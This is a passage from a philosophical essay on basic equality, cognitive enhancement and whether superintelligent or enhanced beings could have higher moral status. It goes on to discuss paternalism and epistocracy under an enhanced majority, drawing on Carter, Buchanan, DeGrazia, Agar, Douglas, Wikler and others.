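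Enhancement makes both replies harder to use. If Ben chose and paid for his implant, his extra ability didn't come from a natural lottery, though an egalitarian can still say that nobody should be able to buy a higher basic status. If a large enough change creates a new kind of being, turning a human into a superintelligence might also create one. Christiano's reason for drawing a line between chimpanzees and humans would then also be a reason to draw one above humans.

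Floris concludes that luck can't explain why we should ignore differences above the threshold, and that a moral attitude must. The attitude must meet three conditions. It must be a fitting response to whatever gives people status, as praise fits someone praiseworthy. It must be basic enough to outweigh most competing duties. It must also be independent of equality, because "respect people equally because they are equals" is circular. Floris doesn't defend a particular attitude. The greater minds make the first condition harder to meet, since respect may fit Ann's abilities, but a reading of a million may call for awe, which can grow with its object.

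### Declining to measure

Ian Carter has proposed an attitude of this kind, which he calls *opacity respect*. To respect people as agents, you may need to check that they meet a minimum standard of competence, but beyond that you don't look inside to measure how good their judgement is. If a friend breaks a promise, you treat him as an agent when you hold him responsible, and more like a faulty machine when you calculate how much self-control he has and how likely he was to fail.

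Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, restates the view in reply to critics. He says that range properties are common in social life and that we can focus on them without denying the differences underneath. For example, a driver who passed the test by one mark has the same licence as one who passed by twenty. He also says that society constructs a person's status and ought to base it on the range property, not on the abilities that vary within the range. On this view, respect requires people not to *act* on assessments of these basic abilities.

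This version can hold even when the gap in intelligence is obvious. An election official may know that one voter is a professor of economics and that the next can't name the prime minister, and still count one vote for each. Similarly, everyone can know that the superintelligence is cleverer than Ann and still decline to give it higher status for that reason.

Christiano had two worries about Carter's earlier version. The first is that it lets us check whether somebody has reached the threshold for personhood, but not whether they have reached a higher one. If higher status is possible, we could be ignoring something morally important, and if it isn't, the argument for equality should show why. The restatement doesn't seem to remove this worry, because a society could construct two statuses as easily as one. His second worry is that opacity respect shows only that we must treat people *as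 if* they were equals. Carter can answer that if society constructs status, being an equal consists in having a proper claim to this treatment. Whether that is enough depends on whether you think Ben's status could be higher than Ann's even in a society that rightly refused to recognise it.

Kirby adds that the duty of opacity might vary in strength. If we mustn't examine people's abilities because doing so undermines their agency, it seems worse to undermine more agency than less. The superintelligence would then have a stronger claim than Ann to keep its abilities private, although people would have more reason to want to know about them.

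Opacity is harder to defend when a policy needs information about ability. Gabriel Wollner, whom Floris cites, objects that we often can't help people without finding out what they are unable to do. Floris thinks opacity is also the wrong attitude towards children, who have a right to protection and education that nobody can provide without looking closely at them. Compared with a superintelligence, most adults might need help as children do. Courts also examined people's states of mind while still holding them responsible. Kirby notes that in English law, provocation reduced murder to manslaughter because the killer had temporarily lost self-control.

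An AI that maximised goal-attainment power would have the same difficulty. It would need a model of how reliably each person chooses, which is close to what Carter says we shouldn't act on. If it offered everyone the same menu to avoid measuring them, some people would be worse off, because the best menu length depends on the chooser. It could offer a short menu and a long one and let each person pick, though people who choose badly may also pick the wrong menu.

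*Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter, 2019) distinguishes two ways to limit the duty of opacity respect. On a "state only" account, the duty applies only between the state and its citizens. On a "twofold" account, individuals must show opacity respect for one another's basic abilities, and the state must also show it for certain abilities that aren't basic. The AI in Soareverix's post acts as both a servant, fetching burritos, and a government, settling borders. On the state-only account, it could study your judgement in order to serve you, but not in order to decide the size of your domain. Its designers might have to build two separate systems so that what it learned while serving you couldn't influence that decision.

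### Rationality as status or as talent

Christiano thinks that once we accept the line between persons and animals, we have to choose between two ways of treating differences above it.

We could accept that more rational people have somewhat higher status. Society would then give everyone an equal opportunity to develop their rational capacities, and would offset the effects of strength, beauty and, in many circumstances, IQ on how well people's lives go. But it would allow some people to live better lives when their greater moral, artistic or intellectual capacities made those lives better in themselves. Christiano calls this inequality modest, which may be fair when readings run from 90 to 110. It wouldn't be modest if we included the superintelligence, because the principle doesn't limit how much better its life could be.

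The alternative is to treat differences in rationality like differences in talent, which are no reason for one person to have a worse life than another. Suppose two people with the same education both love a Beethoven quartet, but one understands it much more deeply because of greater rational capacity. If a drug could help the other listener, it would seem unfair to withhold it. Christiano says this sense of unfairness is hard to explain if rationality determines status, because we respond to status but have no reason to raise it. He leans towards the talent view.

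The talent view counts Ann, Ben and the superintelligence as equals and gives Ann a claim to enhancement. It doesn't give the dog one, because making a dog rational would create a different being. But the view also seems to imply that we should move some capacity from the better listener to the worse one if we could. Christiano resists this, partly because we shouldn't take away part of someone's self, and partly because advancing human rational capacities is valuable in its own right. He thinks the second reason also significantly weakens the case for moving *resources* to the worse listener as compensation. If that reason applies to machines too, it could be strongest where the gap is largest, and the superintelligence might keep most of what Ann could otherwise claim.

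### The same potential at different sizes

According to Premise 2, people have the relevant capacity to different degrees. Some philosophers answer that the differences are negligible, because even Einstein was close to the rest of us when compared with other animals. This is plausible for Ann's neighbours, who are at most 20 points apart and at least 80 points above the dog. But Ben is 200 points above Ann, and she is only 90 above the dog. If 90 points are enough for a difference in status, it is hard to see why 200 aren't.

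Kirby looks instead for a property that people have equally *because* of how it relates to their unequal capacities. Boxes of one cubic metre and a hundred cubic metres hold different amounts, but each can be empty, half full or completely full. Kirby develops this idea from Herbert Spiegelberg, who argued that the moral value of an effort depends on how much of your own ability you used, not on the result. In outline:

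1. An agent's capacities determine the most good it could do, r. Greater capacities make r larger.
2. The good that it actually does, e, can be anything from 0 to r.
3. The moral value of its performance is m = e/r.
4. So every agent can achieve any m from 0 to 1, however large or small its r is.

Suppose Ann could do at most 10 units of good and does 9, while the superintelligence could do 100,000 and does 50,000. Her m is 0.9 and its m is 0.5. She has performed better, although it did more than 5,000 times as much good.

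On this account, no being can be above the range, because m can't exceed 1 however capable the being is. The superintelligence falls within the range if it can act better or worse. However, a machine built to always do the most good it could would have an m of 1 whatever happened, and it might not count as an equal because it couldn't act worse.

The options also have to be continuous. If Ann can only do 0, 5 or 10 units of good, she can't reach an m of 0.9, though Kirby notes that everyone could still reach their own best and worst. A more serious objection is that Ben can agree that he and Ann are equally able to do their best and still ask why this matters more than how much good each can do. Kirby doesn't claim to have settled this and presents the account as a direction for further work. The account does explain how unequal capacities could produce an equal property, which the range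 property alone does not.

### What equal status settles about agency

Kirby's account could lead directly to a view close to equal agency. He imagines two people who are equally brave and generous. One has great abilities and leads a nation through several crises, while the other raises a family in a village. They perform equally well morally but affect the world very unequally, and Kirby tentatively suggests that this is unjust. If so, society should give people equal opportunities to make a difference, as far as it can. This view would face the same problem as equal agency with people like Cara, who get almost nothing out of resources.

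The other accounts imply less. Equal status does rule out giving Ben extra weight for being cleverer, such as by tripling his term in the sum because of his chip reading. When the AI chose the split of 4 units with the largest P, with x = 1, Ann got 2.6 and Ben got 1.4. With Ben's term tripled, Ann would get about 2.2 and Ben about 1.8.

They don't have to reject any of the original rules, because none of them (equal resources, equal agency, the largest sum and the largest P) depends on which person holds which power. Equal liberties are also compatible with large inequalities, as when Ben claimed most of the hours on the computer. Christiano says basic equality also allows punishment, special care for your own children, and differences that result from people's choices, as long as these follow from principles that apply to everyone.

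But he also argues that it is arbitrary to let one person fare worse than another unless something about their worth or their choices justifies it. On the talent view, Ben's skill at turning resources into options isn't such a reason, so an AI couldn't justify giving him all 4 units just because he would get more out of them. Christiano's principle concerns how well people's lives go, not how much agency they have. It would allow Ann to have much less agency than Ben, as long as her opportunities for a good life were as good as his.

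## Whether a greater mind could have higher moral status

Most defences of equality between Ann and Ben rely on a threshold that both meet. They leave open whether there is a higher threshold that Ben or a superintelligence could meet and Ann couldn't. A *post-person* is a hypothetical being whose capacities so far exceed those of persons that it might have higher moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible and whether creating one would be wrong.

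### Accountability as a threshold

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that enhancement could make people far more capable without raising their status. In outline:

1. Persons have their status because they can be accountable. They can give reasons, respond to other people's reasons and hold one another responsible.
2. What matters is whether a being has this capacity, and not how well it uses it.
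3. Enhancing a person improves a capacity that the person already has.
4. So the result is an enhanced person, and not a being with a higher status.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. Buchanan defends it by considering what follows from having the capacity at all. We must reason with an accountable being instead of manipulating it, and we need a special justification to coerce it. He finds it difficult to see how having *more* of the capacity could make a comparably important difference. He also asks anyone who believes in a higher status to describe what would earn it, though he admits that failing to imagine something doesn't prove it incoherent.

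*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) reports the philosopher Stan Husi's view that premise 2 creates an implausible asymmetry. Suppose the range for persons starts at 50 on the chip and Ann's reading is 100. If she lost 60 points, she would no longer have a person's status, but if she gained 60, her status wouldn't change. A driving test has the same asymmetry, so the idea is coherent, but people designed the test that way for a purpose. Buchanan needs some other reason to think that moral status works like this.

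Another puzzle is what higher status would consist in. If it is already wrong to sacrifice a person for the greater good, a post-person seems to have no further protection to gain. The philosopher Jeff McMahan answers that this protection comes in degrees. It could be right, for example, to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to stop its reactor from destroying a town. If it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 1,000 others, it might still be wrong to kill a being with higher status to save that many. McMahan's answer explains what higher status could mean, but not which capacities would give a being that status.

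### Reliable and haphazard moral agents

David DeGrazia argued that Buchanan's reason for ranking persons above animals is also a reason to rank post-persons above persons. He imagines a population of enhanced humans in 2145. They typically learn ten to twelve languages and are impartial whenever morality requires it. They judge as well under stress as they do at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a psychological disorder. To them, ordinary people look like haphazard moral agents. His argument is roughly this:

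1. Some animals are slightly accountable. A dog's owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family.
2. Persons rank above dogs because they are vastly more accountable.
3. So a large enough difference in degree makes a difference in status.
4. Post-persons would be vastly more accountable than persons.
5. So post-persons would have about as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above dogs.

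Buchanan rejected premise 1. He said that even the most intelligent dogs can't be accountable for reasons at all, so dogs and persons differ in kind rather than degree. He also argued that if every increase in accountability raises status, then some ordinary people rank above others. If only large increases do, DeGrazia must say where the second threshold is, which he hasn't done.

The dog is a poor example of accountability, because it may only have learned a habit. DeGrazia's other example, a young child who can be expected not to hit people, is harder to dismiss, because children come to understand reasons over several years, with no obvious moment when the capacity appears. The dilemma isn't decisive either, since nobody can say exactly where the first threshold is. But we have independent reasons to believe that the first threshold exists, such as the wrongness of treating people as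 livestock, and DeGrazia offers no equally persuasive reason to believe in a second.

DeGrazia himself tentatively prefers to give up levels of status. He would give all sentient beings the same status and treat them differently only because their interests and capacities differ. If a lifeboat will sink unless someone goes overboard, the dog should go because it has less to lose by dying. This view removes the post-person's higher status over us, but it also removes our higher status over other animals. The philosopher Thomas Douglas pointed out that it might not protect ordinary people much, since enhanced beings would probably have more interests, and stronger ones. Ann might then have to go overboard before a post-person because she would have less to lose.

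### Statuses that nobody can describe

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Nicholas Agar defends the possibility of higher moral statuses without trying to describe them. Following Douglas, he distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement changes a being's status, while above a *weak* one, moderate improvements don't but larger ones might.

A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. The best and worst intermediate students may differ a lot but still belong in the same class, and anyone who improves enough moves up. If personhood is like the intermediate class, all the people we know could have equal moral status, and Ben could still be on his way to a higher one.

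Agar then explains why nobody can describe that class. If a kind of reasoning is what makes a being a post-person, anyone who properly understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would already be a post-person. Similarly, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result about the limits of proof in arithmetic, can reproduce the main steps of the proof. So we would be unable to describe higher statuses whether or not they exist, and our failure isn't evidence against them. (This seems too strong for some of the abilities in DeGrazia's example. You can understand perfect impartiality without being able to achieve it.)

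Agar's positive case is an inductive argument:

1. Practical reasoning can improve without limit. In this respect it is like mathematics, and unlike knowledge of English, which someone could in principle complete.
2. The range of mental powers that we know about contains three statuses, which belong to rocks, sentient animals and persons.
3. The range above us is vast, so it probably contains at least one more.

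He compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets, where people have only one inhabited planet to reason from, while he has three moral statuses.

Step 3 is still a large leap from three cases. A bank balance has no upper limit either, yet it falls into only three categories: overdrawn, zero and in credit. Agar would answer that we should defer to sincere beings who are much cleverer than us, and that they would probably recognise a fourth status. He trusts better mathematicians when they tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But the mathematicians have nothing to gain from the answer, whereas post-persons would be judging their own rank. They could be sincere and still biased, as DeGrazia suspects humans are about animals.

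Schwitzgebel suggests that higher standing could come from something new instead of more of the same. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be capacities that we are just as unable to conceive of. His suggestion depends on two premises:

1. Moral standing rests on more than one feature. Sea turtles may have some standing because they feel pleasure and pain, and humans may have more because they can also follow ethical norms.
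2. There is no clear reason to think that humans have every feature that matters.

If both premises are true, some being might have a property Z that we can't imagine and that gives it higher standing than ours. Premise 1 is easier to reject, because someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, for example, would deny that Z could raise a being's standing. The conclusion is also only that such a being is possible, so nobody could use it to tell a being with Z from one that merely claimed to have it.

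Agar's three statuses may support Schwitzgebel's idea better than they support Agar's own. The step from rocks to animals came with a new capacity, feeling. If Buchanan is right about dogs, the step from animals to persons also came with a new capacity. A further step would then seem to require another one, and a superintelligence with a million points of the capacity persons already have might still have the same moral status as Ann.

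### Whether ordinary people would be demoted

Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, makes a stronger claim. He thinks that people who base status on respect for persons are committed to ranking post-persons above everyone else, and not just to admitting the possibility. For the sake of argument, he grants Buchanan's view that nothing ranks above full moral status. He then reasons as follows:

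1. Beings with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status, those with only rudimentary ones have partial status, and those with neither have none.
2. If post-persons exist, they have sophisticated capacities.
3. In that case, ordinary people's capacities are rudimentary.
4. So post-persons would have full status and ordinary people would have partial status.

Step 3 is the hardest to accept. Ann can reason and answer for her conduct just as well after post-persons arrive as before. Her capacities become rudimentary only if "sophisticated" means something like "as good as anyone's", but Buchanan's threshold doesn't depend on how capable others are, just as a driver's licence doesn't depend on how well others drive. Terrill also defines post-persons as radically enhanced people who have a higher status, and says that this rules out Buchanan's assumption of equality from the start.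 But Buchanan could accept the definition and say that no possible being fits it.

Terrill's practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. He suggests that anyone worried about being demoted should work to strengthen protections for beings with partial status, which for now means animals. If people established a rule against harming such beings just because it was useful, that rule would also protect Ann if she turned out to be one.

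Gray reaches the opposite conclusion, that radical enhancement would *lower* a being's status:

1. Radically enhanced beings will probably be able to control their mental states directly.
2. Our lack of this control is a large part of what makes us vulnerable.
3. Moral status depends on vulnerability.
4. So these beings would have lower status than we do, even if their inner lives were more valuable than ours.

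Gray supports premise 1 with existing technology. Doctors use electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some cases of depression. One long-term heroin user reported that cravings rose and fell with the electrode settings. In mice, researchers have changed feeding and hunting behaviour by shining light on modified brain cells. Gray imagines that people might one day choose a mood from presets on a smartwatch.

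The problem is premise 3. Some people have mutations that greatly reduce the pain they feel, but killing them is no less wrong. Vulnerability seems to affect how much help someone needs, not their moral status. A strong swimmer needs a lifeguard less than other people do, but has just as much right not to be drowned. Control over your moods also doesn't protect you from death, and a being with a more valuable inner life might lose more by dying.

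### What ordinary people could lose

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons even if they always behaved well, because behaving well towards ordinary people might come to require less. His argument relies on the distinction between a *supreme emergency*, in which sacrificing someone is the only way to save a much larger number, and a *supreme opportunity*, in which sacrificing someone would bring others a great benefit.

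1. It is wrong to sacrifice persons for supreme opportunities because nobody involved has a higher status than they do.
2. Post-persons would have a higher status.
3. So it could become permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the benefit of post-persons. For example, post-persons might use them in medical experiments, since their close relationship would make them good models of post-persons' diseases.
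4. Ordinary people probably wouldn't get enough in return. Monkeys have helped researchers to study Parkinson's disease, but doctors wouldn't treat a monkey ahead of a human patient.
5. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so we shouldn't take the risk.

Agar doesn't claim to be certain that any of this would happen. He thinks a moderate probability is enough, as it is for harm from climate change.

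Agar discusses an obvious alternative to Premise 1, which is that it may be wrong to sacrifice persons because they can reason. They would still be able to reason after post-persons arrived. He prefers his own explanation on the grounds that it is generally permissible for beings with higher status to use those with lower status. For example, we feed carrots to rabbits and test treatments on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys aren't persons, so both explanations allow these uses, and the examples don't support one over the other.

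Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that higher statuses are possible but disputes the last two steps. Step 4 compares ordinary people with real monkeys, which humans often mistreat, but Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Douglas argues that the right comparison is with monkeys in a world where humans treated them exactly as morality requires. Humans might then owe the monkeys a lot of compensation, and it isn't clear that the monkeys would be worse off than in a world without humans.

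This is a good reply to Agar, but it depends on his generous assumption. Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, points out that higher status alone gives us no reason to expect a being to behave well. If it did, humans would treat animals much better than they do.

Douglas objects to step 5 by imagining a god-like observer of a world that has all of today's sentient animals but no persons. Creating persons would leave the other animals worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it isn't obvious that the observer should refrain from creating them. The value of post-persons' lives could similarly outweigh the harm to ordinary people. If existing people became post-persons and remained themselves, they would benefit too. Fabiano answers that people also have reasons of their own to avoid an outcome that makes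 their lives worse, whatever its value from an impartial point of view.

In separate work, Douglas argued that even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity might not get worse. For example, using invented scores, suppose ten dogs have an immunity of 1 each and ten people have 10 each. Five of the people then become post-persons with 20 each, and the other five fall to 8 each.

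The total rises from 110 to 150, and the protection of the dogs, the worst-protected beings, is unchanged. But leximin ranks the new distribution lower because five people, now the next worst off, have fallen from 10 to 8. If all ten people had risen to 20, leximin would have ranked it higher. The ranking therefore depends on both the rule and how many people remain unenhanced. The five people who fell to 8 could also reasonably complain that they have lost something, even if the distribution as a whole is better.

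### Gaining more and counting for more

A being could also take priority over Ann without having a higher status. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider artificial minds whose claims to resources and influence might be much stronger than any human's, and distinguish two kinds. A *super-beneficiary* gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, like Nozick's utility monster. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status, so the same benefit counts for more when it goes to that being.

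Suppose an hour of computer time gives Ann 1 unit of well-being. One digital mind gets 100 units from the same hour. Another gets 1 unit, but its well-being has 100 times the moral weight of Ann's.

| | Well-being from one hour | Weight of each unit | Value of giving it the hour | Value of sparing it 1 unit of pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Super-beneficiary | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
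| Super-patient | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the aim is to produce as much value as possible, Ann loses the hour to either the super-beneficiary or the super-patient. But when everyone faces the same pain, sparing the super-patient matters more than sparing Ann, while sparing the super-beneficiary does not. So if all persons have equal status, the super-patient's claim fails but the super-beneficiary's does not. Super-beneficiaries are also easier to believe in. The Alignment Forum's *super beneficiaries* gives the speed of digital hardware as one reason they might exist, whereas the case for super-patients depends on one of the contested arguments for higher status.

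The number of digital minds could matter as much as their nature. The forum post *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes that they could greatly outnumber humans because they are so much faster to create. A companion post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways of outweighing humans. Together, a million digital minds just like Ann would outweigh her, but none of them would be a super-beneficiary.

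This distinction assumes that we can count minds. Schwitzgebel imagines a mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge some or all of them. It might count as one person for some purposes and as more for others, and he thinks this could give it a partly superhuman moral standing. If every copy could claim an equal share of agency, the being could enlarge its share just by splitting before the resources were divided.

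### From higher status to more agency

Suppose a post-person does have higher status than Ann. It may seem to follow that it should have more agency:

1. The post-person has higher moral status than Ann.
2. So its interests count for more than hers.
3. So it should have more agency than she does.

Step 3 doesn't follow. Agar understands higher status as a stronger entitlement to certain benefits and less liability to certain harms, and neither has to include a wider scope to act. Most people think a newborn has full moral status, but its parents decide almost everything that happens to it. A person quarantined with a dangerous infection also keeps full status. Even if it would be wrong to kill a post-person to save 1,000 people, it wouldn't follow that the post-person should have more land.

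Higher status could give a being more protection without more scope, depending on what the status permits. Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in supreme emergencies. In that case the post-person could have the same domain as Ann but be safer inside it. Agar expects a larger difference that would also apply to supreme opportunities. Post-persons could then do things to ordinary people that nobody may do now, which would widen post-persons' agency at other people's expense. The same would happen if the AI in Soareverix's proposal settled every border dispute in favour of the being with higher status.

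Higher status could also increase the post-person's agency by giving extra weight to its interest in having options. How much it does so depends on the rule for dividing resources. Suppose there are 4 units of resources to divide between Ann and a post-person, each unit would give either of them 1 bit of power, and the post-person's power counts three times as much as Ann's.

- Under the largest weighted sum, the post-person gets all 4 units.
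- Under Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse score, with x = 1 and the post-person's term tripled, it gets about 2.8 and Ann gets about 1.2.
- Under equal agency, they get 2 each, because the rule doesn't give anyone extra weight.

A being of ordinary status can also have a good claim to a wide scope. When Ann could use only 3 of the 8 units, Ben could take the other 5 without claiming to matter more than she did. Surgeons, unlike the rest of us, may cut people open because their patients consent and benefit.

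Buchanan worried more about unequal rights than about unequal status. Gray describes his analogy with two card games, bridge and the much simpler Go Fish. Bridge players may keep Go Fish players away from their table, because they can't contribute to the game. Enhanced people might similarly form kinds of cooperation that others couldn't join, and have more rights within them, although everyone would still have the same moral status. The analogy is most convincing when the people left out have other kinds of cooperation to join. If the enhanced ran the only economy, Ann would have no alternative, and her equal moral status wouldn't restore the options she had lost.

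## Competence and authority over others

Suppose Ben and people like him become the majority and agree that Ann has the same moral status as they do. They might still want to make some of her decisions for her because she makes them badly, which is a question of her competence to manage her own life. They might also want to run the whole society because they would run it better, which is a question of authority over other people.

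The philosopher Daniel Wikler defended a version of the first claim in a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good.

### How surroundings make people incompetent

Wikler starts from a practice few people object to. Societies may stop adults with serious cognitive impairments from voting, making certain financial decisions or going where they like. *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction to the book that contains his chapter, explains that egalitarians can accept this because they claim only that all *competent* people should have the same civic status, not that everyone is equally able.

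He then argues that competence depends partly on where a person lives. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes a passage in which Wikler says that people with mild intellectual disabilities may do well on certain farms and run into trouble when they move to a city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and this makes its less able residents incompetent. Wikler's argument is roughly this:

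1. If people can't manage safely in their surroundings, society may restrict their liberties as far as it must to protect them from serious harm.
2. Whether people can manage depends on how demanding their surroundings are, as well as on their abilities.
3. The majority arranges the surroundings to suit itself. Less able people have no right that rules out every arrangement that puts them at a disadvantage.
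4. An enhanced majority would build surroundings that ordinary people couldn't manage.
5. So it could restrict ordinary people's liberties for their own good.

In the passage Hanson quotes, Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to do this and answers, "In a word: yes." *Human Enhancement Ethics* calls his answer tentative, but adds that in some circumstances the enhanced might even have a duty to treat ordinary people this way.

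Something like premise 4 may already be true. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* suggests that advanced societies need more and more cognitive ability to manage their complex processes. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues cite an estimate that completing a US tax return takes an IQ of about 90, so more than 20% of adults would be unable to do it.

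But the tax return also shows that the practice Wikler starts from is narrower than it looks. Nobody appoints guardians for a fifth of American adults; they get an accountant or a relative to fill in the form, and they keep their rights. A society that followed the same practice with Ann would restrict her only if she faced serious harm that help couldn't prevent.

### Which standard of competence the argument needs

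Wikler distinguishes a threshold view of who qualifies for full civic status from a relativistic one. "Threshold" could mean two different things here, so there are three standards to compare:

- Fixed ability: you are competent if your ability reaches a certain level, whatever the world is like.
- Comparison: you are competent if you aren't too far below most other people.
- Coping: you are competent if you can manage safely where you live.

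Suppose Carl scores 40 on a test of practical reasoning, Ann 100 and Ben 300. Managing alone requires a score of 30 on a farm, 60 in today's city and 150 in a city that people like Ben have built for themselves. The fixed level is 60. The comparison standard requires half the typical score, which is 50 today and would be 150 once most people are like Ben.

| Who is competent? | Fixed ability | Comparison | Coping |
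|---|---|---|---|
| Carl on a farm today | No | No | Yes |
| Carl in today's city | No | No | No |
| Ann in today's city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ann on a farm, once most people are like Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann in Ben's city | Yes | No | No |

Wikler's conclusion doesn't follow under the fixed standard, because Ann stays competent everywhere. It follows under the comparison standard, but that standard is hard to believe, because Ann would lose her liberties on a quiet farm when strangers became cleverer, even though her own life had become no more dangerous.

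The argument is harder to dismiss because it needs only the coping standard, which also fits the example of the farm and the city. If competence means being "able to manage safely", the same standard takes more intelligence to meet in some places than in others. Someone who says that all adults above a threshold of competence have equal liberties may overlook this and think of the threshold as fixed.

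### The classical-liberal reply

Michael Gentzel answers Wikler in *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* (2023), arguing that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict normal ones. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, quotes Mill's principle that nobody may stop a person "of ripe years" from living as they choose merely for that person's own benefit. Society may interfere only to protect others. Under this principle, being more intelligent doesn't entitle someone to restrict another adult for that adult's own good.

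This reply doesn't work if competence means coping with one's surroundings. Ann can't cope in Ben's city, so she would count as incompetent there, and the same liberal principle would let Ben restrict her. Gentzel therefore needs a standard that doesn't rise with the demands of the surroundings, and a reason for setting it at a particular level. If the standard is 60 only because coping in today's city takes 60, there is no reason to keep it at 60 in a city where coping takes 150.

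A better standard for his purposes would be whether people understand what they are choosing and can weigh it against their own aims. Ann can do this when she decides whom to marry, what to believe or how to spend her evenings, and she could do it just as well in Ben's city. She might not understand a loan agreement written for people like him, but a liberal state could refuse to enforce the agreement against her, which is a much smaller step than appointing a guardian. The drawback, if it is one, is that some people whom societies now restrict would get their liberties back. Carl, for example, may fully understand what it means to marry even though he can't manage alone in a city.

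Wikler's argument also faces a problem with people who could be enhanced but refuse. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal state in which safe genetic enhancements are available to everyone. Many people reject them because they distrust the government, scientists and drug companies, as some did with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Over time, they and their descendants fall behind in health, intelligence and wealth. Bognar thinks that everyone could still have the same civil and political rights, since many countries already have large differences in health without similar differences in rights. He also argues that officials must not treat the refusers as incompetent, because a choice that irrationally ignores good evidence is still the person's own, and denying this would soon lead to coercion.

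The coping standard doesn't seem to rule out that coercion. Enhancing Ann would be the most complete cure for her incompetence, and it might restrict her less in the long run than a lifetime of supervision. Her refusal could prevent this only if it counted as competent. But if she rejected a safe treatment that would let her cope, the majority could treat that as further evidence that she can't look after herself.

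### Changing the surroundings instead

Wikler is right that less able people can't veto everything that puts them at a disadvantage. A library may stock books that Carl can't read. But it doesn't follow that the majority may make a place dangerous for some of its residents and then take away their liberties to keep them safe. If a council digs trenches across the pavements, it should fence them off before it tells blind people to stay indoors.

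This fits the usual liberal view of restrictions. According to *Ecological Engineering*, liberals hold that even minor restrictions need a justification, and those who allow paternalism at all tend to allow it only when the benefits clearly and greatly outweigh the harms. If Ben's city could make itself safe for Ann at a modest cost, the main benefit of restricting her would be to save everyone else the trouble of making it safe.

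Changes to the surroundings can help a great deal. Just sorting the shop's 144 options onto shelves raised the weaker chooser's power from 1.1 bits to 4.6. Ben's city could offer plain versions of contracts, safe default settings, and a waiting period before any irreversible decision. If this wasn't enough, it could restrict Ann in one area only. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without reducing the protection they need. If Ann couldn't follow Ben's financial markets, someone might have to countersign her large investments, but she would keep control of her home, her job and her vote.

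At some point, keeping the city simple enough for Ann might hold everyone else back a lot. Ordinary people could then have their own district, no more demanding than a city is today. Ann would keep her liberties there, but she might lose her influence over what the enhanced did elsewhere, even when it affected her district. Noema's essay on equality warns that the danger from genetically modified people is that they will try to leave the political conversation.

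### A test for today's paternalists

Hanson uses Wikler's case to challenge people who think their superior minds justify ruling the lives of others. He asks whether they would let future people with greatly enhanced minds rule theirs. Wikler raises a similar doubt, asking whether we are right to be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet".

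A paternalist could say yes. Many people already accept that they can't buy certain medicines without a doctor's permission, and they might accept similar rules from someone wiser than any doctor. A paternalist who says no has to stop restricting Carl or find a relevant difference between him and Ann. The difference could be that Ann meets a fixed standard of understanding and Carl doesn't. It can't be the size of the gap, because Wikler's case supposes that the enhanced are as far above ordinary people as ordinary people are above those society now judges incompetent.

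If we object that the enhanced should adapt their city before they restrict anyone, Carl could make the same objection about ours. The test shows that someone's views are inconsistent, but not which of them to change. It may give people more reason to rethink how they treat Carl than to accept rule by Ben.

### Extra votes and competent electorates

Political power needs a separate argument because voters help to decide what happens to everyone, not just to themselves. Mill's principle doesn't protect an equal right to vote, since it allows interference to prevent harm to others. In 1861 Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, but never enough for them as a class to outvote the rest of the community. Everyone who met some basic conditions, such as being able to read and write, would have at least one vote.

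Suppose a town has 1,000 voters and gives its enhanced voters extra votes under Mill's limit:

- If 100 are enhanced, they can have up to nine votes each. That gives them 900, the same as everyone else together, and a tenth vote each would let them outvote the rest.
- If 300 are enhanced, they can have two each. Three would give them 900 against 700.
- If 600 are enhanced, they already outvote the others with one vote each.

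In Wikler's scenario the enhanced are a majority, so Mill's limit wouldn't protect anyone. Ordinary people would need rights that no majority could vote away.

The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further than Mill and defends *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. As *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports, he first argued that uninformed and irrational voters should choose to stay at home, and then that the state shouldn't let them vote. His case relies on a comparison with juries:

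1. A jury that ignores or misunderstands the evidence wrongs the defendant.
2. Voters also make important decisions, and the state enforces them on people who never agreed to them.
3. So people have a right to a competent electorate, as defendants have a right to a competent jury.
4. If universal suffrage produces an incompetent electorate, it is less unjust to exclude the incompetent voters.

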